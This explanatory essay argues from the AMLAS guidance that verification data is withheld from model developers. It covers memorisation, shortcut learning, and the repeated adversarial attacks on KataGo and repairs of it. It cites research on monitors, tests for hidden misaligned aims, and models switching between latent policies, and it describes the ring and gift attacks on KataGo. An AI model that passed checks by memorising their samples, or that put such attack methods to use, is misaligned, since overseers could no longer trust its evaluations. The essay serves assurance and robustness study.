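# Why verification data must be withheld from model developers: memorised failure samples and robustness to whole failure classes

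## The rule and the argument behind it

Verification data is the set of examples an organisation uses to judge a machine-learning model that its developers consider ready for release. Safety guidance requires that the people who build the model not see this data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) explain why in Note 32 of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They warn that developers who can see the verification data are likely to end up with techniques that "circumvent specific samples in the verification set", while neglecting the wider problem of generalisation, which means correct behaviour on inputs that played no part in development.

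AMLAS is a method for showing that a machine-learned component is safe enough to put into a larger system such as a car, an aircraft or a hospital's diagnostic software. Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli wrote it at the University of York. Engineers work through six stages, from setting the safety requirements to deploying the model, to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The current statement of the method is the journal version by the same six researchers, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). By the time it was published, other teams had applied AMLAS to software that recommends drug doses for sepsis and to emergency braking for pedestrians.

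In AMLAS, the word "shall" marks requirements and notes only explain, so Note 32 is not itself a requirement. AMLAS does require an organisation to keep verification sufficiently independent of development, and to log the measures that kept the verification data away from the developers. Medical-device regulators have adopted a milder principle. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised ten principles of good machine-learning practice, one of which is that training data should be independent of test sets, according to RAPS's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025). On its face, this principle calls only for separate data, so a developer could follow it and still have looked through every test image.

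### Three data sets

AMLAS divides the data three ways, according to who uses it and when.

Developers use development data to train the model and tune the settings of the training process. It includes what machine-learning practitioners call "validation data", a confusing name. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), the survey from which AMLAS grew, points out that validation in machine learning is a frequent check by the development team during training, whereas in software engineering it is an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs.

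Developers use internal test data to compare the models that come out of this process. They do not train on it, but the test results still affect what the final model is like. In the worked case of Paterson and colleagues, developers train a large number of candidates, find several that meet the safety requirements on the internal test data, and pick the one with the best balance of missed and false detections. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the internal test shows more errors on images with bright sunlight, so the developers collect more sunlit images.

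Verification data is used only after the development team has declared a model fit for release, and a separate process collects and manages it. It can also include deliberately awkward cases that, as Ashmore and colleagues note, would be out of place in training data.

Paterson and colleagues state that their method is mainly for traditional components, such as neural networks that classify images, and not for large language models. They focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with correct answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and there may be no fixed data set to withhold. Instead, an independent team plans how it will test the finished model, and the developers cannot see that plan while they work.

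Their demonstration is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. In the developers' own 1,000 random trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and averaged about 16 timesteps in those zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to an obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 timesteps, so the model failed both requirements. The drop in success could be chance, since the standard error with 250 trials is about three percentage points, so the time in unsafe zones is stronger evidence. The demonstration does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the verification team found the weakness by choosing harder starting positions. It does show that a model can narrowly pass on average while doing worse under one particular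 condition.

### Stop signs in fog

An image detector is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training feeds it labelled images, measures its error on them with a formula called the loss, and changes the values to reduce the loss. Only the training images enter this calculation, so the model can do well on them and badly on others. This is called overfitting, and Hawkins and colleagues treat it as a common problem with several partial remedies.

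Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs with a camera. They require the car to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, and they single out fog as a hard condition for the car's sensors.

Suppose a detector misses the stop sign in 40 foggy images during verification. Each image is a *failure sample*, an input on which the model behaves wrongly. The *failure class* is everything that goes wrong for the same reason or under the same conditions, which here means stop signs in fog, including in places nobody has photographed. The verification team sends the 40 images to the developers, who add them to the development data and retrain the model. The retrained model finds the sign in all 40.

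Somebody then collects 300 new foggy images. The model misses the sign in 54 of them, or 18%.

Allowing for sampling error, the true miss rate in fog is probably between 14% and 23%. If the 95% requirement applies to these images, the model can miss at most 5%, so it falls far short. Anyone who tested only the original 40 images would have concluded that the fault was fixed.

### From failure samples to withheld data

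The case for withholding data takes three steps:

1. Training can fix the failure samples without fixing the failure class.
2. A test on samples that shaped the model gives the same result whether or not the class is fixed.
3. To find out whether the class is fixed, an organisation therefore needs samples that had no influence on the model.

Hawkins and colleagues start from a modest premise. They argue that developers can put any single failure sample into the training set and then find some model that avoids the failure on it. This doesn't show that the model avoids failures on the rest of the class. Developers need not cheat or be careless for this to happen, because adding known failures to the training data is ordinary practice.

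The point about testing is easier to see with some arithmetic. Suppose there are two possible new models. The robust one misses 1% of stop signs in fog, while the other has merely memorised the 40 images and misses 18%. How much should a perfect score on 40 images raise anyone's confidence that they have the robust one? By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | robust) / P(pass | memorised).

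If neither model was trained on the 40 images, the robust model gets all of them right with probability 0.99⁴⁰, about 67%, and the other model with probability 0.82⁴⁰, about one chance in 2,800. The ratio is nearly 1,900, so a perfect score would be excellent evidence of robustness. If the 40 images were in the training set, both models pass almost for certain. The ratio is then about 1, and the same perfect score leaves the odds practically unchanged.

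*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, makes the same argument about tests for hidden bad aims in AI models. It compares two people looking for a French speaker. One asks people to translate a phrase, and the first who can do it turns out to speak French. The other, Bob, puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person round the corner who can say a particular sentence in French. Passers-by who speak no French look the sentence up and collect the money, so Bob's test no longer identifies French speakers, even though the sentence is no easier than before.

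The essay also acknowledges that secrecy cannot make up for a weak test. Suppose that only 1% of candidate models are good and that good ones are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones. Then a pass raises the chance of having a good model only to about 2%, even if nobody trained against the test. Secrecy preserves whatever information a test carries, but 300 secret images taken in clear weather would carry no information about how a model performs in fog.

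The important word in the conclusion is "influence". Training on an image is its most direct form, but developers also let an image influence a model when they use scores on it to choose between two models, or change the training data after reading a list of errors. This is why the internal test data cannot double as verification data, even though no model has ever trained on it. Hawkins and colleagues want "the information concerning verification data" hidden from developers, not just the files.

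AMLAS also allows formal verification, the use of mathematics to show that a model has a stated property. A valid proof holds no matter what data the developers have seen, but the proofs available for image detectors are narrow. For the fog case, Paterson and colleagues suggest a tool called DeepCert, which can establish that fog below a certain density will not change the model's answer *for each sample in the verification set*. If the developers had trained on those samples, the proof would still hold, but only for those samples. Paterson and colleagues add that such techniques do not yet scale to the networks that much of industry uses, so for most real systems the evidence has to come largely from tests on withheld data.

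### A poor repair and a ruined measurement

Note 32 conflates two objections to letting developers train on verification failures. The first is that the repair will be poor, because developers will fix the sampled failures but not the rest of the failure class. The second is that those samples can no longer be used to measure how well the repair worked. Either objection can hold without the other, though people often treat them as one.

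Suppose that in the fog example the developers train on the 40 images as before, but the new model misses only 3 of the 300 fresh ones. Training on the failures was then a good repair, because the model learned something general about signs in fog. Its score on the original images is still 40 out of 40, the same as when the repair was bad, so that score can no longer be used to tell a good repair from a bad one, and the 300 fresh images are needed instead.

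The original example has the opposite combination, a poor repair and a sound measurement. The developers fixed very little, perhaps, but the 300 images had played no part in their work, and so the 18% is a trustworthy figure. ("Perhaps" because the example does not include the old model's miss rate on the same 300 images. If that was 60%, training on the 40 did a good deal of good, though not enough.)

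Good repairs of this kind do occur in practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise further training to improve language models' scores on publicly available safety benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents were optimising directly for those scores, which Note 32 warns about, but the best methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents were not optimising for. Anthropic, the AI company where part of the team worked, reports that the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The held-out benchmark makes the result believable, because a superficial improvement could have looked like a real one on the benchmarks used for optimisation.

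The distinction affects what an organisation does with a failure it has found. If the only objection were that training on failures makes a poor repair, developers could train on more varied images of fog, and a team that had learned to do this could reasonably ask to see all the data. The objection about measurement applies however skilled the developers are. It allows training on failures, but a sample used in training can no longer be used to judge the result, so someone has to hold others back. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay with the French speakers, treats this as a problem of allocation, in which some signals of good behaviour are more useful in training and others in reserve, and what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure the outcome.

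Withholding forty images of a real weakness deprives developers of valuable training material, and the better the images would work as a repair, the greater the loss. Experiments are needed to show how often such training repairs the whole failure class and how often it repairs only the samples, but Note 32 cites no such experiments.

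## How training can fix the examples and leave the fault

Suppose developers take one of the 40 foggy images in which the detector missed a stop sign and add it to the training data.

The detector gives each image a number p between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the image contains a stop sign. For an image that does contain one, a common loss is −ln p, so if p is 0.1 the loss is 2.30. Training then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each of the detector's adjustable values, or parameters, moved slightly. It moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

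new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient.

Repeated steps raise p to 0.99, where the loss is 0.01. In the standard set-up, a formula converts a raw score into p, a value between 0 and 1, and the gradient contains the factor 1 − p. The gradient therefore shrinks as this factor falls from 0.9 to 0.01. After that, training on the image barely changes the model, whatever the model has learned from it.

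This calculation has no term for fog, so a training step on one image changes the scores of other foggy images only as a side effect. Roughly, another image's score rises if the same parameters influence both scores in the same direction. If the detector processes two foggy scenes through largely separate parameters, correcting one does little to correct the other.

Training can also fix the examples in a great many ways. Forty images impose forty conditions on a model that may have a million parameters. In the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum, there are at least 999,960 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any of the 40 scores. Some of the resulting models detect signs in fog generally and others fail on new foggy images, but they all have the same loss on the 40.

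### Two rules that fit the same points

In a simplified example, two numbers from 0 to 1 describe each image: how red the most sign-like object is, and how clearly it shows an eight-sided outline. In clear weather, stop signs score above 0.6 on both, and other objects score below 0.4 on both. Fog washes out the colour, so foggy signs score between 0.1 and 0.4 on redness but still score between 0.6 and 0.9 on outline. The original detector reports a sign whenever redness is above 0.5, so it makes no mistakes in clear weather but misses every sign in fog.

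Developers add three foggy signs, with (redness, outline) values of (0.15, 0.85), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.35, 0.65), and retrain. Here are two of the models that could result:

- The *patched* model keeps the redness rule, but also reports a sign at any point within 0.05 of one of the three added points.
- The *outline* model reports a sign whenever the outline score is above 0.5.

Neither model makes errors on the training data. Suppose new foggy signs are spread evenly over the square they can occupy, which has an area of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The patched model finds only those inside three discs with a total area of 3 × π × 0.05² ≈ 0.024, so it misses 74% of the signs, while the outline model misses none.

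With more samples the patched model would do well too. Forty foggy signs scattered at random over the square would bring its miss rate down to about 6%, even though it still has no general rule. But that is an accident of having only two dimensions. If images differed in ten independent ways, with the same range and the same radius, forty patches would cover less than two millionths of the space. (Real networks do not draw neat discs, so this only shows the direction of the effect.)

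### Evidence that networks memorise

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary image networks have ample capacity to memorise individual training examples. The researchers gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. No rule linked the images to their labels, yet a network called Inception still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. It scored 9.8% on test images, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 86% on the test, so training accuracy could not distinguish the two versions. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

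The result is a decade old, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from it in describing what a theory of generalisation has to explain. But it is limited evidence about repairs, because Zhang and colleagues had randomised all the labels, which left no rule to learn and made memorising the only option. When they randomised only some of the labels, test accuracy fell steadily as the share rose, so the networks were learning whatever regularity remained while memorising the exceptions. A network trained on forty foggy images could learn to handle fog in general or only memorise those images.

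Memorisation became something one could measure with Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Train a model many times with a given example in the data and many times without it. Then

memorisation of the example = P(correct on it | trained with it) − P(correct on it | trained without it).

A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only because the example was in its training data. This includes more than rote learning, since an example that taught the model a good general rule would also score high if it were the only one of its kind.

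Feldman argues that accurate models often have to memorise in this sense. Data sets contain many small subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed in foliage, and a sample of n images will include exactly one example of some of them. If a subpopulation makes up about one n-th of all cases, memorising its single example improves accuracy, because more of its members will turn up later. If it is far rarer, memorising the example gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish these two cases, so the most accurate learner memorises both. In a numerical example with 50,000 samples from a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that failed to fit them would have an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible.

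The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text support the theory, though it is unclear how far the theory's settings apply to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

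Feldman assumes that fitting one member of a subpopulation makes the model more likely to be right about the others. If so, training on a single foggy image could repair its whole subpopulation. But subpopulations depend on how the model represents images, and they need not match any category that people would name. An engineer's single failure class, "stop signs in fog", may be dozens of subpopulations in the detector's internal representation, such as signs in thin mist at noon and signs in dense fog under headlights, and training on an example from one may not help with the rest.

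### Memorisation inside language models

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings of bits, which contain nothing to generalise from, and found that the models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, forty yes-or-no answers would take about eleven parameters, plus whatever the model needs to recognise the forty inputs. On real text, the models memorised individual samples until the data exceeded their capacity, and only then began to replace those memories with general patterns. A few dozen failure samples take up so little of a large model's capacity that they put hardly any pressure on it to generalise.

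Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. The model first learned to add, and for a while it answered even the mislabelled sums correctly. Later it gave the wrong labels for those sums but still added correctly everywhere else. The researchers then read out the first digit of the answer from the model's intermediate layers. On the memorised sums, the correct digit was still there about half the time, and the wrong one replaced it only at the end.

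A bad repair could do the reverse, with training adding forty correct exceptions to a faulty computation that still runs. Du and colleagues did not test that case, and they used small models and artificial tasks. Their finding makes such a patch plausible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between recalling a fact and using it. They fine-tuned six larger language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on new facts, including that the embryo expresses a protein called IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the facts, but they correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets the proteins that the embryo expresses. They correctly answered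 77% to 98% of questions that asked what two facts had in common, where the answer was often one they had already memorised.

The models did hold the missing information. Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the subject from one layer into another, and accuracy on the two-step questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, though they chose the most effective layers after seeing the results. According to them, fine-tuning had not made this connection because, once a model recalls a fact, the loss and its gradient become too small to change much else.

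### Shortcuts

A model can also learn a wrong rule that holds for all 40 images. Suppose one car recorded all of them on the same road, with a grey pole next to every sign. Training could then raise the score of foggy scenes with grey poles. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, is the standard account of this problem. A shortcut is an easily learned feature that goes with the right answer in the available data but is not what makes the answer right. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a typical symptom, in which a network gives different predictions for the same object in different surroundings.

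Shortcuts are harder to spot than memorised images. A detector that has only memorised the 40 images will do badly on any new foggy images, while one that relies on grey poles will do well on new images from the same road and fail elsewhere.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that separates the right rule from a shortcut. The prompt contains three solved sums, 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by 68 − 60. The solved sums fit both rules, but a model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the sequence of answers gives 4. OLMo3-32B, an open language model, got 81% of such tests right at one point in its training, 0% slightly later and 82% slightly after that, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. This shows how easily a model can move between two rules that fit the same examples, although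 the sums were only in the prompt and the model was not being trained on its failures.

Even stating the right rule doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained language models to read a conversation and answer whether it involved a cyber attack. They then gave a model similar conversations but asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes for the harmful conversations, although it had answered this question correctly before the training. This is probably because the loss scored only the final answer and the question had always been the same, so a model could ignore the question without being penalised. Further training on a wide range of other instructions largely removed the problem.

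Shortcuts and memorisation can also combine. If grey poles account for 37 of the 40 images and the model memorises the other three, the loss is close to zero and almost no gradient remains to steer the model towards the outline. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) finds that misleading correlations are particularly harmful when combined with memorisation, because the loss reaches zero before the model has learned more meaningful patterns.

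### Changing which behaviour appears

A model that memorises or takes a shortcut has learned something new, even if what it learned is inadequate. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model could improve in training without its underlying behaviours changing.

Their idea is that a language model may act like a mixture of several policies, where a policy is a complete way of responding to prompts. The probability of response y to prompt x is then

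π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x),

where the weights w₁ to w_N add up to 1. Training could raise the weights of the policies that do well on the training tasks and leave the policies themselves alone. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which only the weights can change. If policy i earns an average reward of r_i on the training tasks, and the whole mixture earns R, the quantity that sets the weight of policy i changes at the rate w_i(r_i − R). Every policy that earns less than the best one eventually loses all its weight. How the policies behave on other tasks doesn't enter the formula.

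To build such a model, they trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model, on the answers of two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question under the heading "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appeared under both. Alice answers correctly under A and refuses under B, and Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time, and its accuracy was 40% under both headings.

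Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions under A only. Accuracy under A rose to 63%. Under B it fell to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice, and Alice refuses those questions. The same pattern appeared, with small differences, when they changed the details:

| Set-up | Accuracy on the kind of question used in training | Accuracy on the other kind |
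|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, headings A and B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, a larger model | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers in place of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| No headings, two different question sets | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| No names, one policy reasons in English and one in Chinese | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

Another of their constructions resembles a long series of repairs. The headings are years, and each policy answers questions up to a cut-off year and refuses later ones. Training on questions from 2025 fixed the failures for that year, and further training on questions from 2026 fixed the failures for 2026, but accuracy on questions from 2027 remained zero throughout.

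These set-ups are artificial, as Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge. They trained the policies into the model themselves, marked most of them with names and headings, and included none that behaves well everywhere. Leaving out a good policy strongly influences the result, but adding one would not necessarily change it. Suppose a third character, Carol, answers correctly under both headings. Carol and Alice earn the same reward under A, so training on A does not favour Carol for being better under B. In the idealised version, when two policies earn the same top reward, the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead. The experiments therefore show that a repair can fail in this way, but not how often this happens in models that weren't built to demonstrate it.

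### Repair as two failure rates

Whether a model memorises, takes a shortcut or switches between existing policies, the observed failures disappear and others of the same kind remain. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) define repair in terms of both groups. They sort a model's failures into types. For each type m, F(m) is the set of failures that users have observed, and F_U(m) is the set of unobserved ones, future cases on which the model would go wrong in the same way. A repair method generalises well if it uses only F(m) but also makes the model correct on F_U(m), and it is efficient if a small F(m) is enough. The repaired model should also keep its accuracy on a set of benchmark cases.

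One can therefore judge a repair by two failure rates:

- observed failure rate = the share of F(m) that the repaired model still gets wrong
- class failure rate = the probability that the repaired model is wrong on a fresh case from F_U(m).

The 18% miss rate on 300 new foggy images differs from the class failure rate, because the old detector may have got some of those images right. Suppose the old detector misses 180 of the 300, and the new detector's 54 misses are all among them. The observed failure rate is 0 out of 40, and the class failure rate is 54 out of 180, or 30%, so training has repaired 70% of the class. If the old detector had missed only 60, the same 54 misses would give a class failure rate of 90%, and training would have repaired only 10% of the class.

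The gap between the two rates is closely related to memorisation. Feldman shows that a data set's average memorisation score equals, in expectation, the difference in accuracy between the training examples and fresh examples of the same kind.

Tanno and colleagues repaired models without training on any failures. They deliberately mislabelled some training images of digits and objects, collected the test images that the resulting models got wrong, and used half of these failures to trace which training examples had caused them. Removing those examples improved accuracy on the failures without hurting it elsewhere. They kept the other half of the failures out of the search to measure how well the repair generalised.

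### When training reaches the whole class

Training is more likely to fix the whole failure class if the failure samples are numerous and varied. In the example with redness and outlines, the patched model found 26% of new foggy signs after training on three well-separated signs, but would find about 9% after training on three photographs of one sign taken seconds apart. Variety also makes the model less likely to rely on a shortcut such as grey poles, since images from many different roads will not all contain them.

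*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) presents Forge, a system that applies this principle to AI agents. Forge stores a general description of each failure mechanism together with the failed runs that support it. New training cases vary the conditions around the weakness instead of rewording the original failure. In one failed run, an agent accepted only two of the ten payment requests from roommates and coworkers that it was supposed to accept, because it had processed an incomplete list. The stored description includes the missing step but not the payment app, so it can guide new cases on unrelated tasks.

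Training on many examples is not enough to fix the underlying fault. *MatheMagic* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 2,500 sets of examples for each of several altered rules of mathematics. The model did well on that data but largely failed on new data. Experiments with Go programs are a stronger test of the effect of quantity, because the programs can play very large numbers of practice games against a known attack.

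The members of the class must also share something the model can represent. If fog destroys the outline at the camera's resolution, no number of labelled images will teach the outline rule. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that tried to improve a small language model's answers to trivia questions and diagnosed 89% of the failures as facts the model did not know. More training examples could not fix this in a model of that size, and the system stopped at 48.6% accuracy. Trivia questions have little in common, so learning the answer to one doesn't help with others.

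Where a common feature does exist, the effects of narrow training can spread widely. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 1,000 examples of one kind of misbehaviour increased that kind the most but also increased others. Repairs might spread in the same way. Martin and Roger found that training a model to recognise cyber attacks in conversations also helped it spot dangerous actions by AI agents, with 75% of the improvement that training directly on the second task would have produced.

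How far the effects of training extend beyond the training examples also depends on the model's state when training begins. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive saved versions of a language model on the same insecure code. Some versions became more likely to misbehave in general, and others slightly less likely. Training data that repaired a whole failure class in one model may therefore repair only the sampled failures in the next.

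Finally, it helps if the training signal includes more than the answer. The label "stop sign" fits the outline rule, the grey-pole rule and the patches equally well. If developers also mark where the sign is in each picture and train the model to predict its position, a model that relies on the pole will still have a high loss. Dai and colleagues did something comparable inside language models by adding a training objective that aligns a middle layer's representation of a fact with a deeper layer's. Accuracy on two-step questions rose in all four models they tested and nearly doubled in one. But the extra information must affect the loss. Every training example for Martin and Roger's model included the question, and the model learned to ignore it. Developers can make the reason part of a language model's loss by training it on text that explains why a response is right.

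## Systems trained on their known failures and tested on new ones

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers found a weakness that even a poor player can exploit, and that nobody seems to have noticed for several years. KataGo's developer, David Wu, then trained the program on the weakness, and the researchers looked for new failures. The two sides have repeated this several times since, leaving a public record of repairs and retests.

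### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. This attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

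A human in KataGo's position would capture the small group in the middle before the ring was in danger. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the ring is captured. The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

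KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how many it explores. The 2022 version lost 97% of its games to the attacker at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

As in the foggy stop sign example, each misjudged position is a failure sample, and the failure class is all positions in which KataGo overlooks the danger to a ring.

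### Training on the rings

In December 2022 Wu began to start 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. Go players kept finding other versions of the ring, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, although KataGo was using only 32 visits. (With 50 games, the true win rate could still be as high as 7%.)

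Anyone who tested the repair with the original attacker would have approved it. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo, which took 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor). The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It was still capturing rings, but it set them up slightly differently.

The retraining had taken more computing per win than attacking the unrepaired program, so Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make the computing needed to exploit KataGo impractical. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, tested two later versions. A newly retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

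In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attacker to the training data, and the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds a bigger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They estimate that the May 2024 version had received 4.7 times as much training on such positions as the May 2023 version, yet the new attacker did better against it than its predecessor had done a year earlier. The new attacker was built from the older one with only 293 more GPU-days of training, or 0.7% of the computing used to train that version of KataGo.

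Their summary of this defence reports that training on the known positions cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but that an attacker retrained with 8% of the computing used for the defence won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same strategy. They don't give a search setting for the 92%. Since attackers win less often as KataGo searches more, the 56% win rate at 65,536 visits is a better guide to how much of the weakness remains when KataGo plays near its best.

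The same study found a second, unrelated failure class. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from capturing one in return, which revives one of the attacker's dead groups. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. After Wu added its positions to the training data as well, the attacker won none of 200 games. Nobody in the study trained a new gift attacker against the repaired version, so this 0% is the same kind of evidence as the original attacker's 0% in 2023 and may be equally weak.

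### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to protect KataGo's strength in normal play, so he used few of these positions. The repairs may have failed because KataGo trained too little on rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by putting the June 2022 version of KataGo through nine rounds of their own training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo until it was winning again or had used up its training budget.

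In each round of repair, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. The final version beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine attackers relied on rings. The rings varied between rounds in size and position, and above all in the shape of the small group inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human, because the same defence works every time. Tseng and colleagues write that KataGo's internal representations "do not appear to generalize smoothly between these variations".

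The table gives the results for attackers that each version of KataGo had not yet trained on. The last column includes all the training that went into the attacker, including that of the older attackers it started from.

| KataGo version | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's computing as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any repair | 97% | not given | 10% |
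| May 2023 | 47% | not given | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After the nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |

The nine rounds of repairs made the weakness harder to exploit, at least when KataGo searches a lot. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against the final version without letting them practise on the versions in between. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, where the original KataGo had lost nearly every game to its attacker. The repairs also made KataGo somewhat weaker overall. In ordinary games at 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired version beat the repaired one 66% of the time.

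Repairing KataGo over the nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about eighteen times as much. Nearly all the computation therefore went into finding new failures rather than fixing known ones. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and suggest looking for faster ways to produce varied attacks.

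### Changing the network instead

Wu had suggested another explanation for the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and it may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. If so, no amount of training on rings would fix the weakness properly, and a different kind of network might not have it.

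Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points of the board directly. It plays at the level of a top professional. An attacker retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played against such a network, won 2.5% at 512 visits. They concluded that convolution does not cause the weakness.

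Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on a million human games, then tested both on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, with positions that neither network had trained on. The attack's estimated probability of success was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But the games came from attacks on KataGo, so they show how the mixed network handles KataGo's failures, not what an attacker trained against the mixed network would find.

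### Whether an opponent that learns is a fair test

KataGo's attackers search for the spot where it is weakest, whereas fog is not targeted at a stop-sign detector's weaknesses. One could fairly object, then, that a repair that holds up in ordinary use is good enough even if hundreds of GPU-days of searching can defeat it.

People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did, so dangerous rings must be very rare in normal games. An attacker's win rate also measures something different from the class failure rate, because an attacker looks for the worst part of the class and returns to it in every game. A win rate of 56% means that the attacker can steer games into such a part, not that KataGo misjudges 56% of all rings.

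Still, the failures do not depend on an attacker tailored to the exact program under test. The ninth attacker trained only against the version from the nine rounds. When Tseng and colleagues matched it with the December 2023 KataGo, which had gone through Wu's separate repairs, it won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two versions had trained on different samples of the class and had a gap in common. (They do descend from the same original program, and transfer in the other direction was poor: the attacker built for the December 2023 version won only 5% of its games against the nine-round version.)

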